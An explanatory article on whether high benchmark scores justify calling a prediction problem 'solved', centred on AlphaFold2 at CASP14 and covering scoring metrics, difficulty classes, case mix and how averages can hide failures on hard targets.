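# Whether high benchmark scores mean a scientific prediction problem is solved

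## How a prediction benchmark works and how the word "solved" came to be used

A benchmark is a set of test cases with known answers and a rule for scoring predictions. Researchers use benchmarks to compare prediction methods, and in many fields the score on one leading benchmark is the main public evidence that a method works. When scores come near the maximum, someone often declares the problem solved. Whether that is justified depends on more than the score, including how hard the test cases were and how closely they resembled cases used to develop the method. This question arises for coding and reasoning tests of AI models as well as in the natural sciences. In one well-documented instance, the organisers of a long-running benchmark for predicting the shapes of protein molecules announced a "solution" in November 2020, and scientists have argued about the word since.

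### Proteins and their structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are in the chain. The order of the residues is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, called the structure, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Reading a sequence is cheap, but measuring a structure requires X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) or cryo-electron microscopy, and can take a laboratory years. In 2020, public databases held about 180 million protein sequences but only around 170,000 structures, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), an announcement from DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company.

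When he accepted the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's amino acid sequence should, in theory, fully determine its structure. If so, a computer could predict the structure from the sequence without laboratory work, and researchers spent the next five decades trying to achieve this.

### How a blind test runs

By the early 1990s several groups were reporting rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that the methods did much worse in real use, and that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. The usual safeguard is to test a method on held-out cases, which were not in its training data. But if the answers are already public, outsiders have to trust that the developers kept them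 out of training and did not adjust the method after looking at them. A blind test requires much less trust because developers submit their predictions before the answers are published.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind test of this kind. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994, and it has run every two years since. Laboratories that expect to solve a protein's structure soon notify the organisers, who send only the protein's sequence to the predictors as a target. For the fourteenth round, in 2020, 39 laboratories in 15 countries offered 65 proteins and protein complexes, according to *Target highlights in CASP14*, and the organisers cancelled eight because the structures were not ready in time.

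Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, describe the rest of the procedure. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit their models (predicted structures), and automatic servers have 72 hours. In 2020, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions across six categories. Independent assessors then compare the models with the measured structures, and CASP publishes everything. The assessors see group numbers instead of names and may not compete in the part of the experiment they judge. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) repeats the rule against competing for the latest round, which drew over 100 research centres. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported some of that round's first rankings for the Chinese news agency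 Xinhua.

### Templates and alignments

A blind target can still be easy to predict if a close relative has a known structure. Proteins with a common ancestor keep much the same fold long after their sequences diverge, so a predictor who finds such a relative can use its structure as a template, a starting model to adjust. Lupas and colleagues write that templates were the only source of information that worked reliably in the first CASP, and that even then predictors found it hard to produce a model closer to the true structure than the template itself.

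Related proteins can help a predictor even when nobody has measured their structures. Biologists arrange the related sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, one under another, with corresponding residues in the same column. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may disrupt the contact unless the other changes to compensate, so their columns tend to vary together over evolutionary time. A predictor can therefore treat columns that vary together as evidence that the residues touch, however far apart they are along the chain. With enough of this evidence, it can determine the fold.

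The idea of using correlations between residues to find which ones are in contact is as old as CASP, but for years it worked badly. Comparing columns of a sequence alignment two at a time could not distinguish residues in direct contact from residues that were correlated for some other reason. From about 2010, new statistical methods analyzed all the pairs together and did much better, and from 2017 neural networks used the correlations to estimate distances between residues. So in practice, "predicting structure from sequence" now means predicting it from the sequence, its known relatives and whatever the method has learned from the public database of structures.

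### What the score measures

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for Global Distance Test total score. A program lays the model over the measured structure, turning and shifting it until as many residues as possible fall within a chosen distance of their true positions. The search, as *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* describes it, starts by fitting a small set of residues. It then adds every residue that falls within the distance, fits again, and stops when the set no longer changes. The program does this for four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom. CASP's *Results Table HELP* gives the formula, where P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström, and so on:

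GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If a model has 60 percent of its residues within 1 ångström, 80 percent within 2, 95 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75. Roughly, a residue less than 1 ångström off gets full credit, one between 1 and 2 gets three quarters, one between 2 and 4 gets half, one between 4 and 8 gets a quarter, and one beyond 8 gets none.

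This limits how much a model loses for being badly wrong in one place, which was the intent when most models were poor. It also means that quite different models can get the same score. A model scores 75 if three quarters of its residues are perfectly placed and the rest are far from their correct positions. It also scores 75 if the four percentages are 45, 70, 88 and 97, in which case the whole chain is slightly off but almost none of it is badly wrong. GDT_TS uses only one backbone carbon atom from each residue, so the side chains that branch off the backbone don't affect the score.

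Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A largely random model scores around 20. At around 50, the overall course of the chain is right, and at around 70, the model is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct.

Measured structures contain errors of their own, so above a certain score, somewhat below 100, a higher score no longer means a better prediction. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* treats 90 as a reasonable value for this experimental ceiling, because two crystal forms of the same protein score about 90 when compared with each other. Kryshtafovych and colleagues arrive at a similar figure from the trend lines of earlier rounds, while Lupas and colleagues claim experimental accuracy only for scores above 95. The figure of 90 is therefore an approximate convention.

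### Easy targets and hard ones

Many proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold more or less independently. Predictors may get each domain right but the angle between them wrong, in which case the assessors usually split the protein and score the parts separately. Each item they score is called an evaluation unit, and the 2020 round had 96. Splitting a protein can raise its scores. *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment of protein* (Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) describes a viral protein whose best score was 77.1 as a single unit. The assessors kept it whole, but splitting it in two would have given best scores of 88.0 and 89.6.

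Each unit then goes into one of four difficulty classes. The labels come from "template-based modelling" (TBM) and "free modelling" (FM), which is prediction without a template.

| Class | Resemblance to known structures | Units in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy | A clear template exists | 27 |
| TBM-hard | A template exists but is harder to use | 31 |
| FM/TBM | Only remote structural relatives | 15 |
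| FM | No detectable relative | 23 |

Kinch and colleagues assigned the classes by plotting every unit on two axes. The first axis combined how well the unit's sequence matched the best template they could find with how closely its structure overlapped the most similar known structure. The second was the average GDT_TS of the 20 best servers on that unit. For units near a boundary, they also used other measures, such as how varied the sequences in the alignment were.

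Difficulty in this sense depends partly on the protein and partly on how well that year's automatic methods performed. Three small proteins without a convincing relative were classed as TBM-hard because each was a simple pair of helices and the servers did well on them. DeepMind entered no server in 2020, so its results did not count toward the server average. But other groups' servers had improved enough to blur the boundaries between the four divisions, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe as no longer very relevant.

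A benchmark's case mix is its shares of easy, medium and hard cases. CASP's mix depends on what laboratories are working on at the time. AlphaFold2 got its scores in the 2020 round, which had a harder mix than the 2018 round. Units from the same family as a known structure made up a quarter of the 2020 round, down from 46 percent in 2018, and the 2020 round also had an unusual number of fast-evolving viral proteins.

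### The announcement of November 2020

For most of CASP's history, nobody called the problem solved. After the second round, *The New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and overall progress nearly stopped from about 2002 to 2016. In 2018, neural networks raised the best scores on the hardest targets from around 40 to over 60. The leading entry that year was AlphaFold, from DeepMind, which was new to the contest.

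DeepMind returned in 2020 with a redesigned system, AlphaFold2, which the assessors knew only as group 427. Its models were so far ahead that when organisers and assessors met online in August, assessor Nick Grishin said the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check using a membrane protein whose structure no one knew, so the answer could not have been leaked. They had held X-ray data on the protein for almost a decade but could not work out its structure, because such data lack a piece of information that crystallographers can recover if they already have a nearly correct model. They asked for predictions, and group 427's model let them work out the structure readily. The next best groups' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be used this way.

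AlphaFold2's median score for the round was 92.4, and only modestly lower on the free-modelling targets. On 30 November 2020, CASP's press release *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* announced that an AI solution to the challenge had been found. The body of the release was more careful than its title. It said AlphaFold2 had matched laboratory accuracy on about two thirds of the proteins, and Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, called the problem "largely solved for single proteins". DeepMind said the same day that the organisers had recognised its system as a solution to a grand challenge in biology. MIT Technology Review ran the unqualified headline *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology*.

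Moult said at the close of the conference that the problem was solved for single protein chains. Grishin (2020), presenting his own assessment, wrote on a slide that it had taken 26 years to "solve" the folding problem, putting the verb in quotation marks. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University who had built a rival method, thought the word was justified. But he also half wished that nobody, including himself, had used it, because it had made people angry without advancing the discussion (*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi, 2020).

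The organisers' wording has varied. In their overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the problem "solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins" in one place and write of an "almost complete solution" in another. For the 2024 round, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* makes a weaker claim about a narrower problem, describing the prediction of single-domain folds as "nearly solved".

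None of these people disputed the scores. The median of 92.4 came from comparing predictions with experiment, at one atom per residue, for some ninety evaluation units from one summer. Calling the problem "solved" makes a claim about proteins in general, including the great majority that no laboratory has measured, so whether the word is right depends on more than a high score.

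## Saying what "solved" would require before looking at the score

A claim that a prediction problem is "solved" cannot be tested against a score until someone defines "solved". Without a definition, each reader can choose the meaning that suits them, and people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether the problem is solved. A testable claim about a prediction method specifies six things in advance: which cases it covers, how much error it tolerates, what share of cases must come within that error, what information the method may use, what resources each prediction may require, and how well the method's own confidence estimates must identify its failures.

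### The terms of the claim

A claim's intended population is the full range of cases it covers. For proteins, this might be every natural chain that folds by itself, or it might also include chains that take shape only when bound to a partner, or any sequence a chemist could make. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi asks whether a solution has to handle metals and other co-factors (non-protein components that can alter a structure), artificial amino acids, and designed proteins with folds unseen in nature. Researchers can't answer that from a score. They have to choose the population before they can check whether the benchmark's targets resemble it.

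The tolerated error needs a measure as well as a number. Instead of GDT_TS, many biologists use the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). With the model laid over the measured structure, they square each atom's distance from its true position, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

RMSD squares each error, so a few large errors count heavily. If a model has 100 residues, of which 95 are 0.9 ångströms off and the other five, in a tail, are 15 ångströms off, it looks nearly perfect by GDT_TS, at 95, but mediocre by RMSD, at about 3.5 ångströms.

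AlQuraishi counted how many of 93 AlphaFold2 predictions fell within various error thresholds, measured over all atoms including side chains. A quarter had an RMSD under 1.5 ångströms, half under 2.1, three quarters under 3 and 92.5 percent under 5. The success rate is therefore 25 percent if the tolerance is 1.5 ångströms and 92.5 percent if it is 5. The tolerance should depend on what people want the structures for. Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, say that a drug-discovery programme needs errors below 2 to 3 ångströms. Recognising a protein's overall fold requires much less accuracy.

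Counts of accurate predictions also need care, because published figures for the same models can differ. *CASP14* (2020), a post on the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog, reports that only 36 percent of AlphaFold2's models from that round had errors under 2 ångströms, while AlQuraishi's post reports that half had backbone errors under 1.6. Neither post explains the difference, but one may have scored whole proteins and the other individual domains.

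Setting a tolerance also assumes that each target has one right answer. One of AlphaFold2's apparent failures was a loop of about 30 residues in a coronavirus protein called ORF8. Within days of the Oxford post, another researcher showed its author a second measured structure of ORF8, in which the loop looked much more like the prediction. The author decided that the model had been right after all. A safer conclusion is that the two measurements differ, perhaps because the loop moves, and that predictions of the loop can't be scored fairly against a single structure.

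Of AlQuraishi's 93 predictions, 86 met the 5-ångström tolerance. If those 93 had been drawn at random from the intended population, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 96 percent. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The inputs matter because a method may depend on information that some cases lack. AlQuraishi distinguishes "pure" prediction, which uses only a single sequence, from prediction that also uses related sequences, known structures or experimental data. In his reading, AlphaFold2 performed well when its alignment contained few related sequences. But a newly designed protein may have none.

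People can use a solution only if they can afford to run it. In December 2020 nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaFold2. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that one prediction took between a few hours and a few days on 5 to 40 graphics processors. The Oxford post estimates that 40 of them could cost over £100,000, but that this would still be at least ten times cheaper than experiment.

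A method that fails one time in ten is much more useful if its users can tell which predictions are wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and its confidence estimates flag 90 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. A user who discards everything flagged keeps 865 predictions, only 10 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to just over 1 percent. AlphaFold2 attached an error estimate to each residue, and DeepMind had noticed from these estimates that its model of a coronavirus protein was poor. AlQuraishi thought the estimates might also identify the other failures, but said this was not yet known.

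### Five problems with one name

AlQuraishi complains that people use "protein folding" for several different problems and lists five. The right-hand column gives his December 2020 view of each.

| Problem | Status according to AlQuraishi |
|---|---|
| Structure of a single domain | Solved |
| Structure of a whole chain, possibly with several domains | Solved, though not thoroughly tested on several domains |
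| Structure of a complex of several chains | Beyond AlphaFold2, but now an engineering problem |
| The main shapes that one protein can take | Open, and possibly an engineering problem |
| The path by which a chain folds | Open, and still a scientific problem |

A perfect result on one of these problems can leave another unsolved. AlphaFold2 outputs a finished structure, not the shapes the chain passed through to reach it, so even a GDT_TS of 100 on every chain would not reveal the folding path. Yet a caption in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) says that AI recently solved the question of how a string of molecules folds into its shape. The caption mistakes a solution to the second problem on the list for a solution to the last.

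AlQuraishi's own claim is much narrower. He thinks AlphaFold2 can predict the lowest-energy structure of a single chain to within 3 to 4 ångströms more than 90 percent of the time, given a list of related sequences. He limits this to what he calls "vanilla" chains, which need no co-factor or partner chain. He therefore specifies which chains the claim covers, how much error is allowed, how often predictions fall within that error, and what inputs are required.

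He and two colleagues later revised the part about lowest energy. In *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi note that the public database consists mostly of crystal structures. They conclude that a method trained on it predicts the shape a protein takes under conditions where it is likely to crystallise, which may not be its lowest-energy state in the body.

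### Solved games

Researchers who study games use "solved" much more strictly. In 1994 Victor Allis distinguished three levels. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has established the result when neither player makes a mistake, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Hex, a board game in which players race to connect opposite sides, is ultra-weakly solved on large boards, where the first player can always win but no one knows how. A game is weakly solved if there is also a strategy that secures the result from the opening position. It is strongly solved if there is such a strategy for every legal position, including those that only poor play would reach. Allis required the strategies to run on reasonable computing resources. Without that condition, a program that tried every continuation would solve any finite game.

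In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced a weak solution. They proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play, and their program can get at least a draw against anyone. Working backwards from the end of the game, they first settled all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forwards from the opening until every line the proof needed reached a settled position. The forward search covered only roughly 10¹⁴ of the game's approximately 5 × 10²⁰ positions, because the proof needs just one adequate reply to each move by the opponent. If the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win.

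People had called checkers solved long before. In 1963 a program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a single game against a capable player, and people exaggerated the win until some claimed the game was solved. By 1996, Schaeffer's program Chinook was much stronger than any human player. But a program can beat everyone alive and still lose to a line of play that nobody has found, and checkers wasn't solved until eleven years later. AlphaFold2 in 2020 was in a position like Chinook's in 1996. AlQuraishi counts it as the best method on 88 of 97 targets, which shows how far it was ahead of its rivals but not how often it is wrong elsewhere.

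A strict definition can still allow some error. In 2015, researchers announced a solution to heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Their strategy was approximate, so they had to define how close to perfect it needed to be. They imagined an opponent who uses the best possible counter-strategy and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. If luck could still mask the opponent's advantage after that many hands, they would call the game "essentially" solved. That allowed an average loss of at most a thousandth of the big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, and their strategy lost slightly less. They based the threshold on a lifetime of play rather than on the program's result. Few scientific benchmarks justify their tolerance so clearly.

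### Guarantees for every input

Computer scientists often judge an algorithm by its worst case, the input it handles least well. By that standard, predicting a protein's structure by searching for its lowest-energy fold looks intractable. In *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem*, Unger and Moult (1993) proved the search NP-hard for a simplified model, the year before Moult co-founded CASP.

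A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that no one knows how to solve quickly, such as deciding whether a route can visit every city on a map exactly once. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input size n. With n = 100 and a microsecond per step, n⁵ steps take under three hours, while 2ⁿ steps take about 10¹⁶ years.

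In Unger and Moult's model, each residue occupies its own cube in a grid, and neighbours in the chain must occupy touching cubes. Every pair of residues contributes to the energy according to their types and the distance between them. The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to order items in a row so that heavily weighted pairs end up close together. Unger and Moult turn each item into a residue and put a long stretch of inert filler between consecutive items. They choose the energies so that any fold with an item off a certain straight line has too high an energy, and they make the filler long enough to loop between any two places on the line. An acceptable fold therefore has all the items in a row, and their order solves the original problem. A fast way to find the best fold would also be a fast way to order the items, and no such method is known.

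The proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm, as most computer scientists believe. It also relies on energies that Unger and Moult designed for it, and they acknowledge that they could not prove the result for some simpler models. *Protein folding in the hydrophobic-hydrophilic (HP) is NP-complete* later proved it for the HP model, which has only two types of residue, water-avoiding and water-loving.

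A method could still work on natural proteins. Unger and Moult suggest that evolution may have kept only sequences that fold easily, which would make natural proteins easy instances of a hard problem. Moult could therefore say in 2020, without contradicting his own theorem, that "in some sense, the problem is solved" (quoted in Nature's *After AlphaFold*, 2022). But someone who claimed a solution for every possible amino acid sequence would need a reason to think that none of those sequences are hard instances, and success with evolved proteins doesn't provide one.

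### When scientists stop asking

Outside mathematics, scientists seldom have a proof that a problem is solved. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that science progresses by solving problems, and that an empirical problem is solved when scientists in the field properly no longer regard it as an unanswered question. On his account, a theory can solve a problem if its results come close to the measurements, and a theory that comes closer solves it better. Laudan did not require the theory to be true, and he allowed that a later generation with higher standards might reject the solution.

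The 2020 declaration meets this test fairly well. AlQuraishi thought most people at the CASP conference agreed with the declaration. In *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) called the problem solved and wrote that predicted structures were becoming the necessary starting point for many protein scientists.

Alexander Bird, another philosopher of science, objects in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that Laudan makes progress depend on what scientists accept. Medieval scholars believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If one of them had explained how, in a way that met the standards of the time, then by Laudan's criterion he would have solved a problem and advanced science, even though goat's blood does nothing to diamonds. Bird instead defines progress as gaining knowledge, which requires that the belief be true.

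Laudan's "properly" gives only limited protection, because it refers to the standards of the scientists concerned. In protein prediction, blind testing answers much of Bird's objection for the tested targets, since the models had to match measurements that the predictors had not seen. For proteins that no one has measured, the consensus rests on an inference from those targets. AlQuraishi also noticed that reactions were more mixed among people who worked further from structure prediction. A prediction specialist may properly stop asking the question while a drug chemist properly continues, because the chemist needs smaller errors. Laudan's criterion then gives two verdicts, which can be reconciled only by stating how much error each person can tolerate.

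### Whether prediction is enough

Some of the disagreement is about explanation. *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?* (2007) splits the problem into three questions, as do Dill and MacCallum: which physical forces make a sequence take its particular structure, how it folds so quickly, and whether a computer can predict the structure.

Cyrus Levinthal raised the puzzle about folding speed in the late 1960s. Bouatta and colleagues calculate that a chain of 100 residues trying out shapes at random would need about 10⁵² years, yet most single-domain proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. The general answer, as Dill and MacCallum describe it, is that compact shapes are fewer and lower in energy than open ones, so random motion carries the chain mostly toward lower energy, as if down a funnel. They add that this insight had not been enough to improve computer searches for the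 structure. Biophysicists had therefore explained something important about folding without getting better at prediction, whereas AlphaFold2 improved prediction without providing such an explanation. Bouatta and colleagues say that solving the prediction task does not automatically improve anyone's understanding of the folding process, and they liken AlphaFold2 to a powerful new experimental technique.

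*Statistical Evidence for a Helical Nascent Chain* argues that physics should come first because no black box can reveal the forces that drive folding. It holds that the forces, once identified, are the complete answer and should yield predictions too. In principle they should yield predictions, but Bouatta and colleagues point out that an exact calculation from quantum mechanics is impossible on present computers, and that approximate simulations had folded only small proteins, of 10 to 80 residues. A biologist could therefore know all the forces and still be unable to get the structure of a particular protein.

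The best-known objection to calling protein folding solved is a 2022 letter to *Science* from four structural biologists, Moore, Hendrickson and colleagues, titled *The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved*. They praise AlphaFold and a similar program, RoseTTAFold, but argue that AlphaFold's average backbone error of about 1 ångström is what one would expect from an experiment at a resolution no better than about 4 ångströms. Resolution measures the detail in experimental data, and a smaller figure means finer detail. At 3 ångströms, experimental positions are already far more accurate than AlphaFold's. Predictions alone are therefore too coarse to show how a protein's chemistry works or to design a drug that fits it. They also point out that many proteins change shape when they bind another molecule, which may not have been identified yet.

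Moore and colleagues write that some people will consider the problem solved once any method gives accurate structures from sequences. They describe AlphaFold as a major step towards that, but not the final answer. They themselves would want accurate predictions from first principles, starting with the underlying physics and chemistry.

The crystallographer John Helliwell replied within two weeks in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues* (2022). He tested the accuracy complaint on an enzyme he had studied as a doctoral student in the 1970s, adjusting AlphaFold's model of the human version to fit 2-ångström X-ray data from the sheep version. The adjustment went normally, and the final R factor, which measures the mismatch between model and data, was a typical 21 percent. He could also place a sulfate ion and water molecules that AlphaFold had not predicted. He estimated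 such a model would have saved him about a year.

This shows that the prediction was a very good starting point, but Moore and colleagues had already said that predictions could assist experiments. Their complaint was about predictions used without experimental data, whereas Helliwell had 2-ångström data to correct his model. His example was also easy, because the sheep enzyme's structure had been published in 1995 and AlphaFold had very probably been trained on it. Helliwell defended "solved" only with reservations. He thought an article entitled "Structural biology is solved – now what?" went too far, and wrote that the challenges of structure and motion would remain until prediction methods included realistic forces.

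Dill and MacCallum had suggested dropping the question. They argued that by 2012 protein folding had become a whole field of research, in which new puzzles keep arising. They listed nine unsolved problems, among them how proteins clump together in disease and how tightly drugs bind. AlphaFold2 dealt most directly with one of the nine, the problem of consistently predicting structures to high accuracy. Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance* similarly says that protein folding "won't stay solved". That is a fair point about a field, but a particular question with a stated standard can be solved while other questions in the field remain unanswered.

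If the claim is only about prediction, then prediction is enough. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* equates the folding problem with predicting structures from sequences, and in that sense calls it at least partly solved. Demanding a solution from first principles would then restrict the inputs by forbidding the use of known structures. Dill and MacCallum had a practical reason to want methods that depend less on known structures, because the databases contain few structures for membrane proteins, proteins in motion and proteins without a fixed shape. A method based on physics might still work where there is little data to learn from.

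### The engineering argument

AlQuraishi accepts the word "solved" mostly because of the kind of work that was left. He calls a problem scientific when nobody knows how to solve it, and finding out may take a year or a century. He calls it engineering when competent experts know what has to be done, though the work may be enormous and they may lack the resources for it. AlphaFold2 showed that accurate structure prediction was possible, which nobody had known before. He therefore regards almost everything else on his list as engineering, apart from the folding path and possibly the prediction of alternative shapes. In his words, prediction had reached "the 90% of the problem but 10% of the effort stage".

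He also argues from how people use the word "solved". Some corner cases, such as artificial amino acids, will probably take a long time and a lot of work, and researchers may never finish them all. Requiring all of them would mean never calling the problem solved. He considers that a reasonable choice, but prefers to keep using the word to mean that most of the scientific problem is over.

For ordinary single chains, the argument is convincing, because people had doubted whether such accuracy was achievable. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected a median backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and he says he might have thought AlphaFold2's accuracy out of reach without physical simulation. AlphaFold2 reached 1.6 ångströms in 2020, mainly by learning from data. After that, researchers no longer had to find out whether any method could work, and improving the method further was a different kind of task.

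The argument is circular for cases that AlphaFold2 had not been tried on. Success with single chains proves only that a solution exists for single chains. Extending that conclusion to complexes or unusual chemistry requires assuming that the same ingredients are available, chiefly enough known structures and related sequences. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi wrote the following July that it was fortunate the known structures covered protein folds well enough, and that this raised questions about using the approach for other molecules such as RNA. In his post, AlQuraishi treats collecting the missing data as part of the execution. But if gathering any amount of data counts as engineering, very few prediction problems are scientific ones.

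AlQuraishi had also just misjudged the difficulty of the central problem when he made the forecast, as he admits. He had been too pessimistic, but his error shows how hard it was for even a leading expert to judge how much work remained. Progress on the remaining cases has since been uneven.

People can also disagree about which proteins count as corner cases. Dill and MacCallum note that nearly half of all proteins in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, contain large disordered regions, which have no fixed structure to predict. Whether AlphaFold2 had solved 90 percent of the problem depends on whether the problem includes these proteins. Writers can avoid both using "solved" loosely and demanding perfection by stating how often a method succeeds and on what. AlQuraishi did this when he wrote that AlphaFold2 succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on chains of a particular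 kind.

### General but not universal

The Oxford post, which a doctoral student in protein modelling wrote within days of the announcement, is more reserved. The student was just as impressed by the results, and wondered whether to change research topic, but called AlphaFold2 a general solution to structure prediction but not a universal one. AlphaFold2 had predicted several targets badly, and the targets did not fully represent the proteins of any organism. DeepMind had trained the system on a database that favours proteins that crystallise easily. It was not yet clear how well the method would work when the alignment was shallow or uninformative, as it can be for designed proteins, mutated sequences and some antibodies.

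Most of these reservations concern cases that AlQuraishi would have called corners. The Oxford author leaves them as open questions, while AlQuraishi expects effort to resolve them. The Oxford reading was safer on the evidence of December 2020 because it did not require a forecast, though it did not give a numerical threshold for "general".

### Writing the claim down

A precise claim can state the method's inputs, the property it predicts, the population it covers, the error allowed, the minimum share of cases within that error, the computation required, and the share of failures that its confidence estimates flag. For AlphaFold2 in December 2020, with most of the terms taken from AlQuraishi, the claim would be that it uses a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences to predict the structure that a natural single chain takes under conditions in which it is likely to crystallise,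 provided that the chain needs no co-factor or partner. The claim would also state that the backbone RMSD is below 4 ångströms in at least 90 percent of cases, and that a prediction takes a few hours to a few days on 5 to 40 graphics processors. The share of failures that the confidence estimates flag would be listed as unknown.

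## Working out what an average can hide

A method can succeed in 90 percent of cases and still fail on every case of one kind, if that kind makes up no more than a tenth of the total. How much a benchmark score shows about the hard cases therefore depends on their share of the benchmark.

### Shares and success rates

Suppose someone divides a benchmark into K classes by difficulty. If class k makes up a share w_k of the cases and a method succeeds on a fraction s_k of them, the method's overall score is

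S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The shares add up to 1, so the score is an average of the success rates, weighted by those shares. The formula also works for graded scores such as GDT_TS if each class's mean score replaces its success rate.

Suppose 80 percent of the cases in a benchmark are easy and 20 percent are hard. A method that gets 98 percent of the easy cases and 40 percent of the hard ones right would score (0.8 × 0.98) + (0.2 × 0.40) = 0.864, or 86.4 percent. If there were equal numbers of easy and hard cases, it would score 69 percent. Each score is correct for that mix of cases. But someone who chose the method because of its 86.4 percent score, and who has only hard cases, would get a wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

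A rise in the score is ambiguous too. Getting the last 2 percent of easy cases right would add 1.6 points, and so would raising the success rate on hard cases from 40 to 48 percent.

When two methods are tested on benchmarks with different mixes of easy and hard cases, the worse method can get the higher score. Suppose a rival gets 99 percent of easy cases and 60 percent of hard ones right, and is tested on a benchmark where half the cases are hard. It scores 79.5 percent, which is lower than the first method's 86.4 percent, although the rival is better on both kinds of case. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Testing both methods on the same cases avoids it.

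### The worst case a score allows

Often a developer reports the overall score and the share of hard cases, but not the success rate for each class. Write h for the hard share, e = 1 − h for the easy share, and H and E for the two success rates. Then S = eE + hH, so

H = (S − eE) / h

E is unknown, but it cannot exceed 1, which gives a minimum for H:

H ≥ (S − e) / h

A score of 95 percent on 100 cases means five errors, and in the worst case all five are on hard cases. If there are 20 hard cases, the method got at least 15 of them right, or 75 percent. If there are ten, it got at least half right. If there are only five, it may have got none right. In general, we can be sure the method got some hard cases right only if its score is higher than the percentage of cases that are easy.

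The true figure may be close to this minimum, since methods tend to make most of their errors on hard cases. For the method that scored 86.4 percent, the formula gives a minimum of 32 percent on the hard cases, and the actual figure was 40 percent.

### CAMEO's case mix

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn) is a blind test like CASP, but it runs every week, operated by a group at the University of Basel and the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics. Each weekend the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, publishes the sequences of the structures it will release the following Wednesday. CAMEO sends some of these sequences to automatic prediction servers, which have until the release to return predictions. Until April 2025, CAMEO ran a category for single chains, with up to 20 targets a week.

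Its main score is lDDT, the local distance difference test. For all pairs of atoms within 15 ångströms of each other in the measured structure, a program calculates the percentage of distances that the model gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four percentages. Unlike GDT_TS, lDDT covers side chains and does not require laying one structure over the other.

Between late July 2023 and 20 July 2024, CAMEO sent out 706 single-chain targets, of which 330 were easy, 317 medium and 59 hard. Hard targets made up 8.4 percent of the set, so a server could have averaged as much as 91.6 lDDT while scoring zero on all of them. The highest average that year was 81.7. Going from zero to a perfect score on all 59 hard targets would have raised a server's average by only 8.4 points.

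CAMEO also published scores by class. The table compares three servers over about three months. The all-target averages cover 147 targets, 14 of them hard. The hard-target averages come from CAMEO's table of 13 hard targets for almost the same dates. The middle column is calculated from the other two with the weighted-average formula.

| Server | All targets | Easy and medium (approximate) | Hard |
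|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComplex | 85.7 | 87 | 70.9 |
| SWISS-MODEL | 78.2 | 84 | 21.3 |
| IntFOLD7 | 77.4 | 80 | 55.5 |

SWISS-MODEL, which builds its models from templates, scored about 3 points below OpenComplex on the easy and medium targets and 50 points below it on the hard ones. The overall gap was only 7.5 points because few of the targets were hard. SWISS-MODEL also scored slightly higher than IntFOLD7 overall, although IntFOLD7 scored more than twice as high on the hard targets.

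These averages count a missing prediction as zero. CAMEO also gives averages over only the targets that a server modelled, and these can mislead badly. On the hard targets, the server AIRFold averaged 84.8 by this measure, well above OpenComplex. But AIRFold returned models for just three of the 13 targets, and its average was 19.6 with the other ten counted as zero.

### What CAMEO means by "hard"

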